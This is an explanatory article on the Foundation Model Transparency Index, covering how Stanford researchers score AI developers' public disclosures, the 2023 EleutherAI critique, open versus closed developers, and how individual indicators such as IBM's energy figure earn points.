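# The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Scoring of AI Developers' Disclosure

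## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index is

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of how much information the companies behind major AI models make public. A team of academic researchers, led from Stanford University, checks what each company has published against the same 100 yes-or-no questions and awards one point for each question on which the company has disclosed enough. The team has issued three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thirteen companies in the latest edition averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14.

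Developers earn points only for disclosure, so one that publishes worrying test results can earn the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. Transparency here means public access to information about a developer and its model, while openness means public access to the model itself.

### Foundation models, from raw material to use

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. The model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. The same model may also write software, summarize contracts in a legal product or answer a retailer's customers, and the companies that offer those services often had no part in building it. Image generators such as Midjourney's are also foundation models.

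The model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software runs through a huge number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the examples well. A later phase, called post-training, adjusts the weights again so that the model performs particular tasks and follows certain rules of conduct.

This work requires data, human labor and computing power. Developers collect data by crawling the web, by licensing it from publishers and online platforms, and sometimes by reusing what customers type into their products. They also train on synthetic data, which other models generate. People write sample answers, label material and rate the model's output, often as contractors far from the company's offices. The computing power comes from large clusters of specialized chips, which use electricity and, for cooling, water. The index's founders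 put the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

After building a model, its developer tests what it can do and what harm it might cause, adds safeguards, and decides how to release it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. After release, the developer may monitor how people use the model, write and enforce an acceptable use policy, and respond when something goes wrong. Use of the model then affects workers, customers and the wider economy.

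The index divides its questions along the same path, into three domains:

- **Upstream** covers what goes into building the model. One question asks how much computing power the final training run used.
- **Model** covers the model and its release, including whether the developer tested for risks beforehand and published the results.
- **Downstream** covers use and effects, down to such matters as which business customers use the model most.

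Companies usually offer several models, so the team scores each company on a single flagship model. For the 2025 edition, these included Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participating companies chose their flagships in consultation with the team as of May 2025, seven months before the results came out. A company's total score therefore describes what it had disclosed about one model and the practices around it. The score can become outdated fairly quickly because the industry replaces its leading models several times a year.

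### The problem the founders wanted to address

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) launched the project with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a paper that begins with a pattern they saw in the history of digital technology. A new technology brings benefits, but the companies behind it disclose little about how they build and run it, and the secrecy eventually leads to harm. Their example was social media platforms, which had not been transparent about how they moderated content or shared user data. According to the paper, this contributed to the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

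They believed foundation models were heading the same way, and their main piece of evidence was OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. In it the company declined to give details of the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training, the training method or the construction of the dataset. On the day of the launch, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported Rishi Bommasani's view that companies in the field were becoming less transparent. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

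The comparison with social media is suggestive, but the founders rely on it too heavily. Two episodes from one industry show secrecy and harm occurring together, but they do not establish that publishing information would have prevented the harm. Someone able to act would also have had to read the information and act on it. Developers often said that the missing details were proprietary or that publishing them would be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues replied that the same companies openly acknowledged enormous risks from their models, and that commercial or security worries did not cancel the public's interest in knowing more.

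The founding paper's narrower claim, that in 2023 there was little or no systematic evidence about which developers disclosed what, is easier to accept. People often complained about secrecy, but nobody could say with much precision whether one company disclosed more than another, or which subjects the whole industry disclosed nothing about. A scorecard can provide that evidence whether or not the social media analogy holds.

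This gap has practical consequences. For example, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that outsiders who do not know what data a developer used cannot easily tell which copyrighted works went into its model. The team expects lawmakers, journalists, investors and business customers to use the results for different purposes. A company choosing a model for its own product, for instance, takes on some of that model's risks and has reason to ask how the developer tested it.

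The founders borrowed the project's form from the social sciences, where researchers often break a complex idea into small measurable parts and add them up. They named two precedents, the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and Ranking Digital Rights' Corporate Accountability Index, which ranks technology companies. Stanford HAI also publishes a yearly AI Index, which is easy to confuse with this one but tracks broad trends in the field and does not score individual companies.

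The team openly aims to change the industry as well as measure it. Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives the aim as to "measure and improve transparency in the AI industry", and Wan and colleagues describe the index as both an instrument for studying AI companies and a mechanism for shaping them. These aims can conflict. Researchers who only wanted a measurement might prefer to limit contact with the companies until publication, but this team talks to them at length beforehand because it hopes these conversations will help make new information public.

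### The five steps and the three editions

Every edition goes through five steps. The team first chooses the indicators, the 100 questions used as scoring criteria. It then selects developers, favoring companies with prominent models while seeking some variety in geography and type of model. Next, it gathers information about each company's practices, either by searching public sources or by asking the company to complete a transparency report, which describes its disclosure on every indicator. Researchers then use that information to decide whether the company has earned the point for each indicator. Before publication, the team sends each company its provisional scores, and the company can contest them or, in the later editions, disclose more.

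All ten companies in the first edition responded to their scores, and eight contested some of them.

| Edition | Developers scored | How the team obtained information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted transparency reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers submitted reports; the team compiled the other six from public sources | 40.69 | 95 |

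Meta had the highest total score in 2023 and IBM in 2025. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds the 2025 mean score to 41, while Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), rounds it to 40.

The three mean scores can't be compared directly, because the team changed how it obtained information after the first edition and rewrote most of the indicators before the third. Only six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The share of developers that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 approached for the 2024 edition to seven of the 23 approached for 2025.

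The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) still takes its criteria from that edition's indicators. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) cites the fall in the mean score between 2024 and 2025 as the newest result, though it calls the project the "Foundation Model Openness Index".

### Authors, advisers and declared interests

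The index is a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its authors come from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Seven people co-wrote the papers for all three editions: Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor, Shayne Longpre, Nestor Maslej, Betty Xiong and Percy Liang, who directs CRFM. Alexander Wan of Berkeley joined them for the third edition. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that edition's paper, by Wan and colleagues, in 2026.

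A five-member board has advised the team since December 2023 on how to measure transparency, how companies should disclose information, and how to calculate and present the scores. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, chaired the board when Stanford announced it. The other members are the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, the legal scholar Daniel E. Ho of Stanford, the political philosopher Danielle Allen of Harvard and the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT.

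The board came too late to influence the original 100 indicators, which the team kept for the second edition, so the 2025 list is the first that its members reviewed. The board is not wholly external to the project, since Ho is a senior fellow at HAI and Narayanan directs the Princeton center that Stanford CRFM lists among the index's founding institutions.

Since the results can affect companies' reputations, the authors declare their interests, and in the 2025 paper they deliberately use a broad definition of what counts. Three of the declarations concern people with a leading part in the project:

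- Bommasani, a lead author, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The 2025 paper compares the scores of companies that signed the Code with those of companies that did not.
- Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open models, and is still affiliated with it. The index has never scored that company. Liang was also a consultant to Microsoft until May 2023 and a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011 and 2012.
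- Klyman, another lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that all scores were final before then, that Klyman had no involvement afterwards, and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Two other authors have past ties to companies in the index. Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020, and Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024.

The institutional ties probably deserve more attention than these older jobs. CRFM and HAI have relationships with many of the companies that the team scores, including partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues state that these relationships did not affect the method, data collection, scoring or results. Outsiders cannot test that claim directly, but they can check the scores because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency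 of foundation model developers* (2025) brings together the transparency reports for all thirteen companies. Anyone who suspects that the team favored IBM can review its disclosures indicator by indicator.

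## Transparency as published information, and how it differs from openness

The index defines transparency narrowly, as public access to information about a developer and its model. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the revised journal version of the founding paper, starts from the broader idea that a thing is transparent when people can see it and easily understand it. It then covers only developers' practices "as measured by the information they share regarding their models".

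The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers only on public information they had provided themselves. Scoring published information is practical because two researchers can read a company's documents and usually agree on whether it has named its data sources. They would find it much harder to agree on whether the public understands the company. But a developer can earn points for information that few people can follow, or that nobody outside the company has checked.

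### Good conduct and explainable outputs

A high score doesn't mean that a company behaves well. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with the wages of people who write and label training data. A developer that disclosed paying them one cent an hour would get the point, while one that paid $20 an hour but didn't disclose it would not. They concede that this rule could encourage companies to publish information for show without improving their practices, but they argue that outsiders need the information to judge those practices at all.

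That defense seems right to us but incomplete. A published wage of one cent would give journalists and regulators something to act on, but disclosure and conduct are harder to separate than the wage example suggests. Developers earned the point for one 2023 indicator only if they had rigorously evaluated the risk of unintentional harm and reported the results, so the score partly measures conduct too.

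Many AI researchers use "transparency" in another sense, to mean the ability to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly set this aside. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help assess loan applications. The model's developer could publish its data sources, energy use and safety tests in full and still be unable to explain why the model gave one applicant a low rating, because the answer depends on billions of weights. The 2023 edition included explainability only as one of several properties, alongside robustness and calibration, that a developer could test and report on to earn a point for evaluating trustworthiness.

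### Access to the model

Bommasani and colleagues describe openness as a gradient, from models that a company uses only internally, through those available on a website or through an API, to those whose weights anyone can download. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training data. Of the ten flagship models in 2023, one was fully closed at the time, six were available through an API, one had downloadable weights, and two had both weights and data available. For simplicity, the team calls a developer "open" if people can download its flagship model's weights and "closed" otherwise.

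The label "open" or "closed" describes a developer's flagship model and can mislead when applied to the whole company. OpenAI counted as closed in 2023 because it kept GPT-4's weights private, although it had released the weights of its speech model Whisper and many details about it.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, work out much of its architecture and run independent tests on it. The weights don't show which books and websites the developer copied, what it paid its data workers, how much electricity it used or who its customers are. A developer could publish all of that and still keep its weights private. Openness and transparency can therefore each exist without the other, although they overlap a little in the index's scoring. The 2023 edition gave one point for full access to the model and two for access to the training data. The 2025 edition has one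 indicator for open weights, and others for outside access to the data and the code.

### GPT-4, BLOOMZ, Writer and DeepSeek

Under this definition, GPT-4 scored 48 in the first edition, although OpenAI had kept the model's architecture and training data secret. BLOOMZ, whose weights and data were public, scored only five points more.

The index listed BLOOMZ as the flagship model of Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's models and datasets. BLOOMZ came out of BigScience, a year-long open research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led. The collaboration first built BLOOM, a language model meant to give more people access to AI in underrepresented languages, and then derived BLOOMZ from it.

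A breakdown by subject shows how the two totals ended up so close.

| Subject (number of indicators in 2023) | GPT-4 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (10) | 2 | 6 |
| People who produce the data (7) | 1 | 6 |
| Training methods (4) | 2 | 4 |
| Basic facts about the model (6) | 3 | 6 |
| Capabilities (5) | 5 | 4 |
| Risks (7) | 4 | 0 |
| Measures to reduce risks (5) | 3 | 0 |
| Usage policy (5) | 4 | 1 |
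| All 100 indicators | 48 | 53 |

BLOOMZ scored 21 of the 32 upstream points, which cover how a model is built, while GPT-4 scored seven. OpenAI made up most of the difference by publishing information about GPT-4's capabilities, its risks and what customers were allowed to do with it. BLOOMZ scored no points on risks or mitigations.

Some of GPT-4's points required little disclosure. Its three points for basic facts came from stating what kinds of input the model accepts, stating what kinds of output it produces, and gathering its documentation in one place. Two more came from describing its training stages and their objectives. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call several of the indicators on basic facts and capabilities "very generous".

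Even so, the result is defensible on the index's own terms. A hospital considering a model may find a published account of the model's known risks more useful than the training data, which it has no staff to examine. A researcher who wants to reproduce the model or find out why it fails in Swahili would probably have the opposite priorities, but the total score is the same for both readers.

The order reversed in 2025, when Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps its flagship's weights private, scored 72 and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, scored 32. Releasing the weights directly earns a company only one of the index's 100 points. Writer also prepared its own transparency report, which DeepSeek did not, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The 40-point gap therefore partly reflects Writer's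 willingness to answer the team's questions, though it is unknown how much DeepSeek would have gained by doing the same.

### The critique of October 2023

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a critique of the index on October 26, 2023, on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. Lambert also ran it, with a personal introduction, in the newsletter Interconnects as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). Their main criticism is that the index is presented as a measure of foundation models' transparency but measures how well a company has documented a commercial product.

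The four critics regard transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability, and they object to a total that adds up disclosures with little regard to the harm each might prevent. They write that machine learning researchers consider a project more transparent if it openly releases its data, model and evaluation procedures, because other people can then check the claims and build on the work. They estimate that a model whose makers prioritized those releases could score as low as 30 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They also say that GPT-4 would score zero on an index designed for researchers, because OpenAI released no significant details of how it made the model.

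Lambert's introduction defines transparency differently, as "openness in good faith". This definition reflects Lambert's complaint that the index compares open and closed models directly, with little acknowledgment that outsiders can't verify most of what a closed developer tells them.

The critics also think that the index confuses a model with a hosted service. On their account, a model is a research product that its makers create once, describe in a paper and release under a license. A hosted service is a commercial product that a company runs continuously under terms of service, and it may combine several models with other software. It makes sense to ask a company that runs such a service how customers can appeal a ban, or whether it tells people that they are talking to an AI. These questions don't apply to the makers of a downloadable model, because they don't manage customer accounts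 or run a chat interface.

The critics count more than ten questions that cannot apply to BLOOMZ, or to any research model with a permissive license. For instance, the 2023 edition asked what share of a model's applications belonged to each market sector and how many people the model affected, which Hugging Face had no way of knowing. They add that tracking everyone who had downloaded the weights would have been technically very difficult, if not impossible, and a serious breach of users' trust.

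The critics also thought that the questions about risks and measures against them rewarded companies for publishing material that doesn't make them more transparent. They compare this to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries, which may be a good thing to do but doesn't tell the public any more about the company.

The critics' last main charge is that the team made factual errors in scoring BLOOMZ. The team gave it no point for disclosing who owned the computing hardware, although the model's documentation starts with a link to the BLOOMZ paper, which contains that information. The team also marked BLOOMZ down on details of its data, although its model card links directly to extensive data documentation. The critics also found BLOOMZ an odd choice. They considered the original BLOOM the project's flagship because BigScience had built it specifically to show how to develop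 a model transparently.

When the critics rescored BLOOMZ, they gave it 85%, far above Meta's leading score of 54 in the first edition. They had an interest in the result, since all four had worked on the BLOOMZ project or belonged to institutions involved in it, as they state near the top of the essay. The version in Lambert's newsletter gives a different score, 87%. In that version, the critics also claimed that the index did not reward open weights. In EleutherAI's version, they now acknowledge that it awards a point for full model access and express regret for the oversight.

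We treat the 85% as evidence that 53 was too low, but not as a score comparable to Meta's 54, because the critics reviewed only one model closely and sympathetically. A fair ranking would require reviewing the other nine the same way. Some of their scores would probably rise too, since the critics say they also found overlooked documents for other models.

Bias against the project seems unlikely to explain the low score, because two of the index's authors had contributed to BigScience. Rishi Bommasani worked on its data governance and is one of the BLOOM paper's more than 350 authors, and Shayne Longpre also contributed to BLOOM.

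In one of their weaker complaints, the critics argue that BLOOMZ's license already set out which users and model behaviors were acceptable, so the team was wrong to withhold at least seven points on these matters. A license can restrict what people do with a model, and BLOOMZ earned the point for permitted and prohibited uses. It is less clear that a license describes how the model itself should respond to a request, which is what the indicators on model behavior covered.

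The unanswerable questions about impact also had little effect on BLOOMZ's position in the ranking, because they lowered every developer's total. No developer earned a point for market sectors or for the number of people affected, and BLOOMZ and GPT-4 each got one of the seven points for impact. The questions about customers and enforcement are a better example of the bias, because several closed developers answered them.

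### How far the index team has answered

The team has largely accepted the description behind the critics' central charge and defended it as a choice. The revised paper explains that the team picked established companies because they were likely to last, which would let it track their improvement over time. The paper assesses Hugging Face as a company, using BLOOMZ as the model, while noting that Hugging Face did not build BLOOMZ alone. By the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues explicitly described the index as a tool for measuring AI companies' transparency.

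The choice of developers has moved the same way. BigCode, a research collaboration between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, still took part in 2024, but all thirteen developers in the 2025 edition are companies, so no research consortium has to answer questions about customer service. This change does not show that the questions suited BLOOMZ. The critics had also written that an index of service providers would be extremely useful to customers if it was called one, but the project's name still refers to foundation models.

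The team replies that a developer can usually earn the point for an inapplicable question by saying that it does not do the thing in question. EleutherAI quotes a message in which the team promised points to any developer that discloses that it does not store or sell user data. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may lose the ability to track a model once it releases the weights, but they likewise argue that it can still be fully transparent by making clear how far it monitors use. They kept the downstream questions because AI affects society most directly through its use.

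The critics thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for failing to deny in advance everything that someone might later ask about. We think they were right about 2023, because BigScience finished its work in 2022 and could not have written its documents with an unpublished list of questions in mind. The objection became much weaker in 2024, when the team began asking developers to submit reports, because an open developer could then write that it does not monitor downloads. It still has some force for developers that decline to take part. In 2025 these included DeepSeek and Alibaba, both of which release their weights.

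Rewriting the indicators for 2025 helped in some places. The team dropped the questions about market sectors and about justifying and appealing enforcement decisions, and limited several questions about usage to the distribution channels for which the developer has data. It also added more of what researchers wanted, including a question about code that lets outsiders train and run the model, and another about whether the developer describes its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. But the list has also become more corporate, with questions about a model's top five business customers, its five largest government contracts and an organizational chart of the staff who build it. The 2025 list would suit a volunteer consortium no better than the old one.

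The later method addresses the complaint about missed documents better than it does the others, because a company that writes its own report can point the team to every relevant page.

BLOOMZ got no such benefit. The revised paper came out in February 2025, more than a year after the critique, and still gives BLOOMZ 53 points and no credit for naming the owner of the hardware. It explains some of the other lost points by noting that BigScience had documented BLOOM thoroughly, including the broader environmental effects of building it and aspects of who had created its data, but had not updated that material to cover the extra data and training that went into BLOOMZ. This is a reasonable ground for withholding points on those subjects, but not for the hardware. Hugging Face was one of the eight companies that contested scores before publication. The team kept that correspondence private, so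 outsiders can't tell whether the company raised the same documents and the team rejected them.

Bommasani and colleagues come close to agreeing with the critics on two further points in the revised paper. In a paragraph absent from the 2023 original, they accept that companies with bigger legal teams and more people to write documentation are likely to do better. The critics had warned that the index would favor large incumbents for this reason. Bommasani and colleagues also write that the index may significantly underweight the release of weights, data and code, given how much such releases let outsiders learn.

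The Foundation Model Transparency Index has not adopted Lambert's definition, for good reason. Open weights let outsiders check claims about what a model can do, but not claims about wages or carbon emissions. An index built around openness would tell the public less about those subjects. The argument about verification still holds, because a closed developer and an open one can earn the same point for reporting a test result, even though readers can find a mistake in the open developer's result far more easily.

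### Open and closed developers compared

In 2023 the three open developers (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) averaged 51.3, and the seven closed ones averaged 30.9. The critics took this as a sign of how large the real gap must be, since it showed up even on a test that they thought favored closed commercial services.

About two-thirds of that gap came from the upstream domain, where open developers earned an average of 53% of the available points and closed developers earned 9%. The averages were 51% and 39% in the model domain, and 49% and 43% in the downstream domain. The downstream result surprised some people because a company that runs its own service is much better placed to know how customers use it. The closed companies presumably had more of this information and chose not to publish it.

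Closed developers did lead in seven of the 23 subdomains, including risks, risk mitigations and usage policies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these companies may have more resources or stronger incentives to address these areas. They also caution that they scored some of the best-resourced developers of each kind, so the overall result does not show that open developers in general are more transparent.

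The 2025 results support the caution. The five companies with open flagship models (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) still have a higher mean score than the other companies, but a single company accounts for most of the difference.

| Group in 2025 | Companies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 50.0 | 32 |
| Closed | 8 | 34.9 | 37 |
| Open, without IBM | 4 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
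| Closed, without Writer | 7 | 29.6 | 35 |

Open developers have a higher mean score than closed developers but a lower median. IBM's 95 raises the open mean, while DeepSeek has the median open score. Wan and colleagues therefore split the open developers into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which they count among the most influential open developers, average 30. All three score below the closed mean of 34.9.

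A gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five of the thirteen companies, 199, or about 15%, have a mean of 50 or more. The thirteen are also not a random sample of the industry, since the team chose prominent companies.

Companies' scores differ more by type of customer than by release policy. Wan and colleagues class IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon as focused on business customers, and those four average 68, against 28.6 for the other nine. Among the nine, the three open companies average 29.7, barely above the 28.0 of the six closed ones. The gap is larger in the business group, where the open companies average 80.5 and the closed ones 55.5, but there are only two companies on each side.

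Meta's rankings also show that open weights do not guarantee a high transparency score. Its flagship model was open in both editions, yet the company ranked first of ten in 2023 and ninth of thirteen in 2025. We think the 2023 results are fairly good evidence that open developers disclosed more that year about how they built their models. The 2025 totals do not support a general claim that open developers are more transparent, but there are too few of them to rule it out.

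## The hundred indicators and what earns a point

Interpreting a developer's total score requires knowing what the 100 indicators cover and how complete an answer must be to earn a point. Wan and colleagues give each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory answer.

### One indicator in detail

One 2025 indicator, "Energy usage for final training run", covers whether the developer has disclosed how much energy it used to build the model. Under the notes, the developer must give a figure, usually in megawatt-hours and to one significant figure, and explain how it measured or estimated it. The developer must also make clear whether the figure covers a single training run or includes experiments and other models. The example is an invented answer of about 10,000 megawatt-hours, with a short explanation of how the developer calculated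 it from the amount of computing.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows these specifications beside IBM's answers. IBM estimated that training its model used 757 megawatt-hours of energy. It multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by the 700 watts each chip draws, then by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads. The scorers awarded the point, citing "757 MWh with clear estimation methodology".

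Earning the point does not mean that the figure is right, or even that it describes the flagship model. IBM's flagship in 2025 was Granite 3.3, but the energy figure is for the earlier Granite 3.0 8B. IBM says in another answer that an update such as 3.3 involves new fine-tuning or a revised second phase of training, which the figure presumably leaves out. IBM also reports training the model on 768 chips over 120 days. If the chips had run for that whole period, their combined time would be about 2.2 million hours, well over twice the number IBM used in its calculation. Pauses in training could explain the difference, but IBM's answers on hardware and duration do not mention any, and the scorers gave credit for both answers.

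### Nine more indicators

Some indicators require very little disclosure, while others require information that most companies treat as confidential. These nine, three from each domain, illustrate the range.

| Domain | Indicator | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Crawling | The name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out |
| Upstream | Data language composition | Every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, its share, and the method of identifying languages |
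| Upstream | Organization chart | The structure of the team behind the model and the headcount, or share of headcount, in each part |
| Model | Open weights | The weights themselves, free of charge, though some restrictions on who may download them are acceptable |
| Model | Risk thresholds | Which harms it scores, how it scores them, and what result would block, delay or change a release |
| Model | Versioning protocol | How it labels, updates and retires versions of the model, and how it tells users |
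| Downstream | Users of internal products and services | The monthly active users of each of its top five products that run on the model |
| Downstream | System prompt | The default instructions that the model receives in at least one product or service |
| Downstream | Safe harbor | Its policy on legal action against outsiders who test the model in good faith |

A developer can satisfy the crawling indicator in one sentence. IBM wrote that its crawler often uses the name IBMCrawlerBot and that it follows robots.txt, the standard file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit. The language indicator requires software that can identify the language of each document in a very large collection. IBM reported 80% English, 2.3% French and smaller shares of ten other languages, with 6.9% unknown.

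### Where the first 100 came from

The founding team based the original 100 indicators on research on AI transparency. There were 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators, divided into 23 subdomains. The project's public repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, lists references for each indicator to show why researchers consider its subject important.

The sources ranged well beyond computer science. The questions about data workers drew partly on *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri about the hidden human labor behind online services. Other questions drew on research into dataset documentation, carbon accounting, privacy and usage policies. In the subdomain on risks, the team asked whether a developer had listed its model's risks and explained them in terms a layperson could follow. It also asked whether the developer had tested for accidental harms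 such as bias and malicious uses such as disinformation, and whether outsiders had evaluated the risks.

Research can justify asking about a subject, but the team had to decide for itself how many questions to ask and how demanding to make them. The research was also thinner for some questions than for others. Critics at EleutherAI complained that the team cited only two papers on how to evaluate trustworthiness. One was newer than every model in the 2023 index, and the other was a 2020 policy paper on the general topic. The 2025 list has no separate questions on trustworthiness and treats problems such as unreliability as one kind of risk.

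### The 2025 revision

The 2025 list has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. These totals are close to the old ones, but only nine indicators are unchanged. The team adapted another 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and the remaining 55 are new. It also moved some subjects between domains. Model updates, for example, moved from the downstream domain to the model domain.

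Outside researchers reviewed the draft. Wan and colleagues thank three of them by name, including Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the 2023 critique.

Some of the adapted indicators changed very little. According to the notes on data size in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's transparency report for the previous edition, developers should report the size in suitable units, such as words or images, to one significant figure. The 2025 notes keep this guidance and add that developers should leave out data they acquired but did not train on.

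Other indicators became stricter because the team thought it had been giving points for useless information. The old list gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues no longer consider descriptions such as "text generation" useful, so a developer must now list the capabilities it specifically worked on during post-training. This is an improvement, but the new standard is not very strict. IBM earned the point by listing instruction following, reasoning, code, math and safety, and most of its competitors could probably list the same things.

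The team also clarified the standard for whether outsiders can reproduce a test, which was unclear in the old list. The developer now has to point to open-source code and prompts that others can use to repeat its evaluations. The code need not be what the developer used internally, which leaves some room for error, since Wan and colleagues cite research showing that minor implementation details can have a large effect on results. IBM met the standard by saying that it had used only public benchmarks, which anyone can run with common tools such as EleutherAI's evaluation software.

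Several of the old questions asked for complete lists, and developers often disclosed nothing in response. After talking to companies, the team decided to ask only for the five largest sources of each kind of data by volume, and to be lenient about how a developer ranks them. IBM named five public datasets, starting with FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. But the largest sources are not always the ones that matter most to outsiders. A collection of copyrighted books may be tiny compared with a crawl of the web, yet authors have sued over such collections, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case.

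New questions cover developments that the 2023 list missed. Two are about which models or other tools a developer used to generate synthetic data, and for what purpose. IBM named five models, three of them from other companies. Another is about which agent protocols the model supports. These are common formats that AI agents use to exchange messages with other agents, tools and services, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. The team also reorganized the questions on training data to match the categories in the European Union AI Office's template for developers' public summaries of their data.

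A final group of added indicators covers the company as an organization, including its plans for future models and who reviews a model before deployment. The most unusual of these is the organization chart. IBM reported that 26% of its model team works under a director of model safety and 5% under a director of strategy and marketing. Outsiders could use such figures to compare a company's priorities with its public statements, especially if they could follow the figures over several years.

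### Points for saying "none"

A developer can earn a point by denying a practice, and IBM earned five of its 12 points for data acquisition this way. It stated that it does not train its models on customers' prompts, which earned two points, one for disclosing the sources of usage data and one for how the company notifies users. It also stated that it acquired no new data from human workers, which earned three points, one each for the sources of human-made data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

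This rule makes sense because "none" is a complete answer to a question about sources, and IBM's customers may well want to know that their prompts stay out of its training data. Without the rule, a company would lose points for not training on its customers' data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no point on the same question. The indicator requires the five largest sources of usage data, but Google's answer begins by describing its pre-training dataset as a whole. Google has several huge consumer products, so it probably has much more to disclose about usage data than IBM does.

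However, a denial can depend on how a company classifies its data. IBM lists Scale among its suppliers of licensed data, and the notes on human-made data give Scale AI as an example of a possible source. If IBM licensed existing datasets, its denial is probably correct. But someone must have paid the people who made those datasets, and IBM earned the point on pay and conditions without telling the public anything about their pay.

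The rule also applies to safety measures, where its effect is stranger. A developer could earn eight of the 30 points in the model domain by making the following admissions:

- No outside body evaluated the model before release, and the developer has no contracts with anyone to evaluate its risks (two points).
- The developer does nothing in post-training to reduce risks, and nothing to prevent theft of the weights (five points).
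- It has no explicit risk thresholds for deciding on a release (one point).

For comparison, xAI scored 14 across all 100 indicators. Regulators and customers would learn something important from a developer that admitted all this, but the eight points would not show that it had taken any precautions.

The index team seems to have made a mistake of this kind. One indicator requires the results of risk tests run before and after the developer applies its safeguards. IBM replied that it doesn't test for risk beforehand, because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions is unsuitable for the standard tests. The scorers awarded the point under an exception for a developer that "does not mitigate risk in this way". The next indicator requires the code and prompts needed to reproduce the evaluation. IBM gave the same answer word for word, but the scorers refused the point because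 the exception there covers only developers that do not mitigate risk at all.

The refusal was correct because IBM had already said that it reduces risks through supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which the model learns from sample answers. The other point seems too generous for the same reason. Wan and colleagues name IBM as one of only three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work, although IBM says in its answer that it does not make the comparison.

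### Points for information that somebody else holds

A second rule, added for 2025, covers information that a developer would have to get from another company. The developer earns the point if it says it lacks the information and names the company it depends on. Wan and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model on a cloud provider's computers and needs the provider's records to report its energy use. The rule makes sense because developers aren't penalized for another company's silence, and regulators and customers learn whom to ask.

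How much a developer must explain to earn a point for information it lacks depends on the indicator. For energy, carbon and water, it must be unable to estimate the figure, and it must say what information it lacks and why. For the pay and conditions of data workers, it only has to disclose that it is not aware of them. This is too easy, because a developer chooses its suppliers and could require them by contract to report wages, yet one that never asks can earn the same point as one that publishes the wages.

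The team also generally awards a point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided that the developer makes this clear. A point can then convey little, as with the indicator on compensation for licensed data. IBM said that a contract prevented it from discussing what it pays Webhose, one of its four suppliers, and that it pays the other three "a license fee", without giving amounts.

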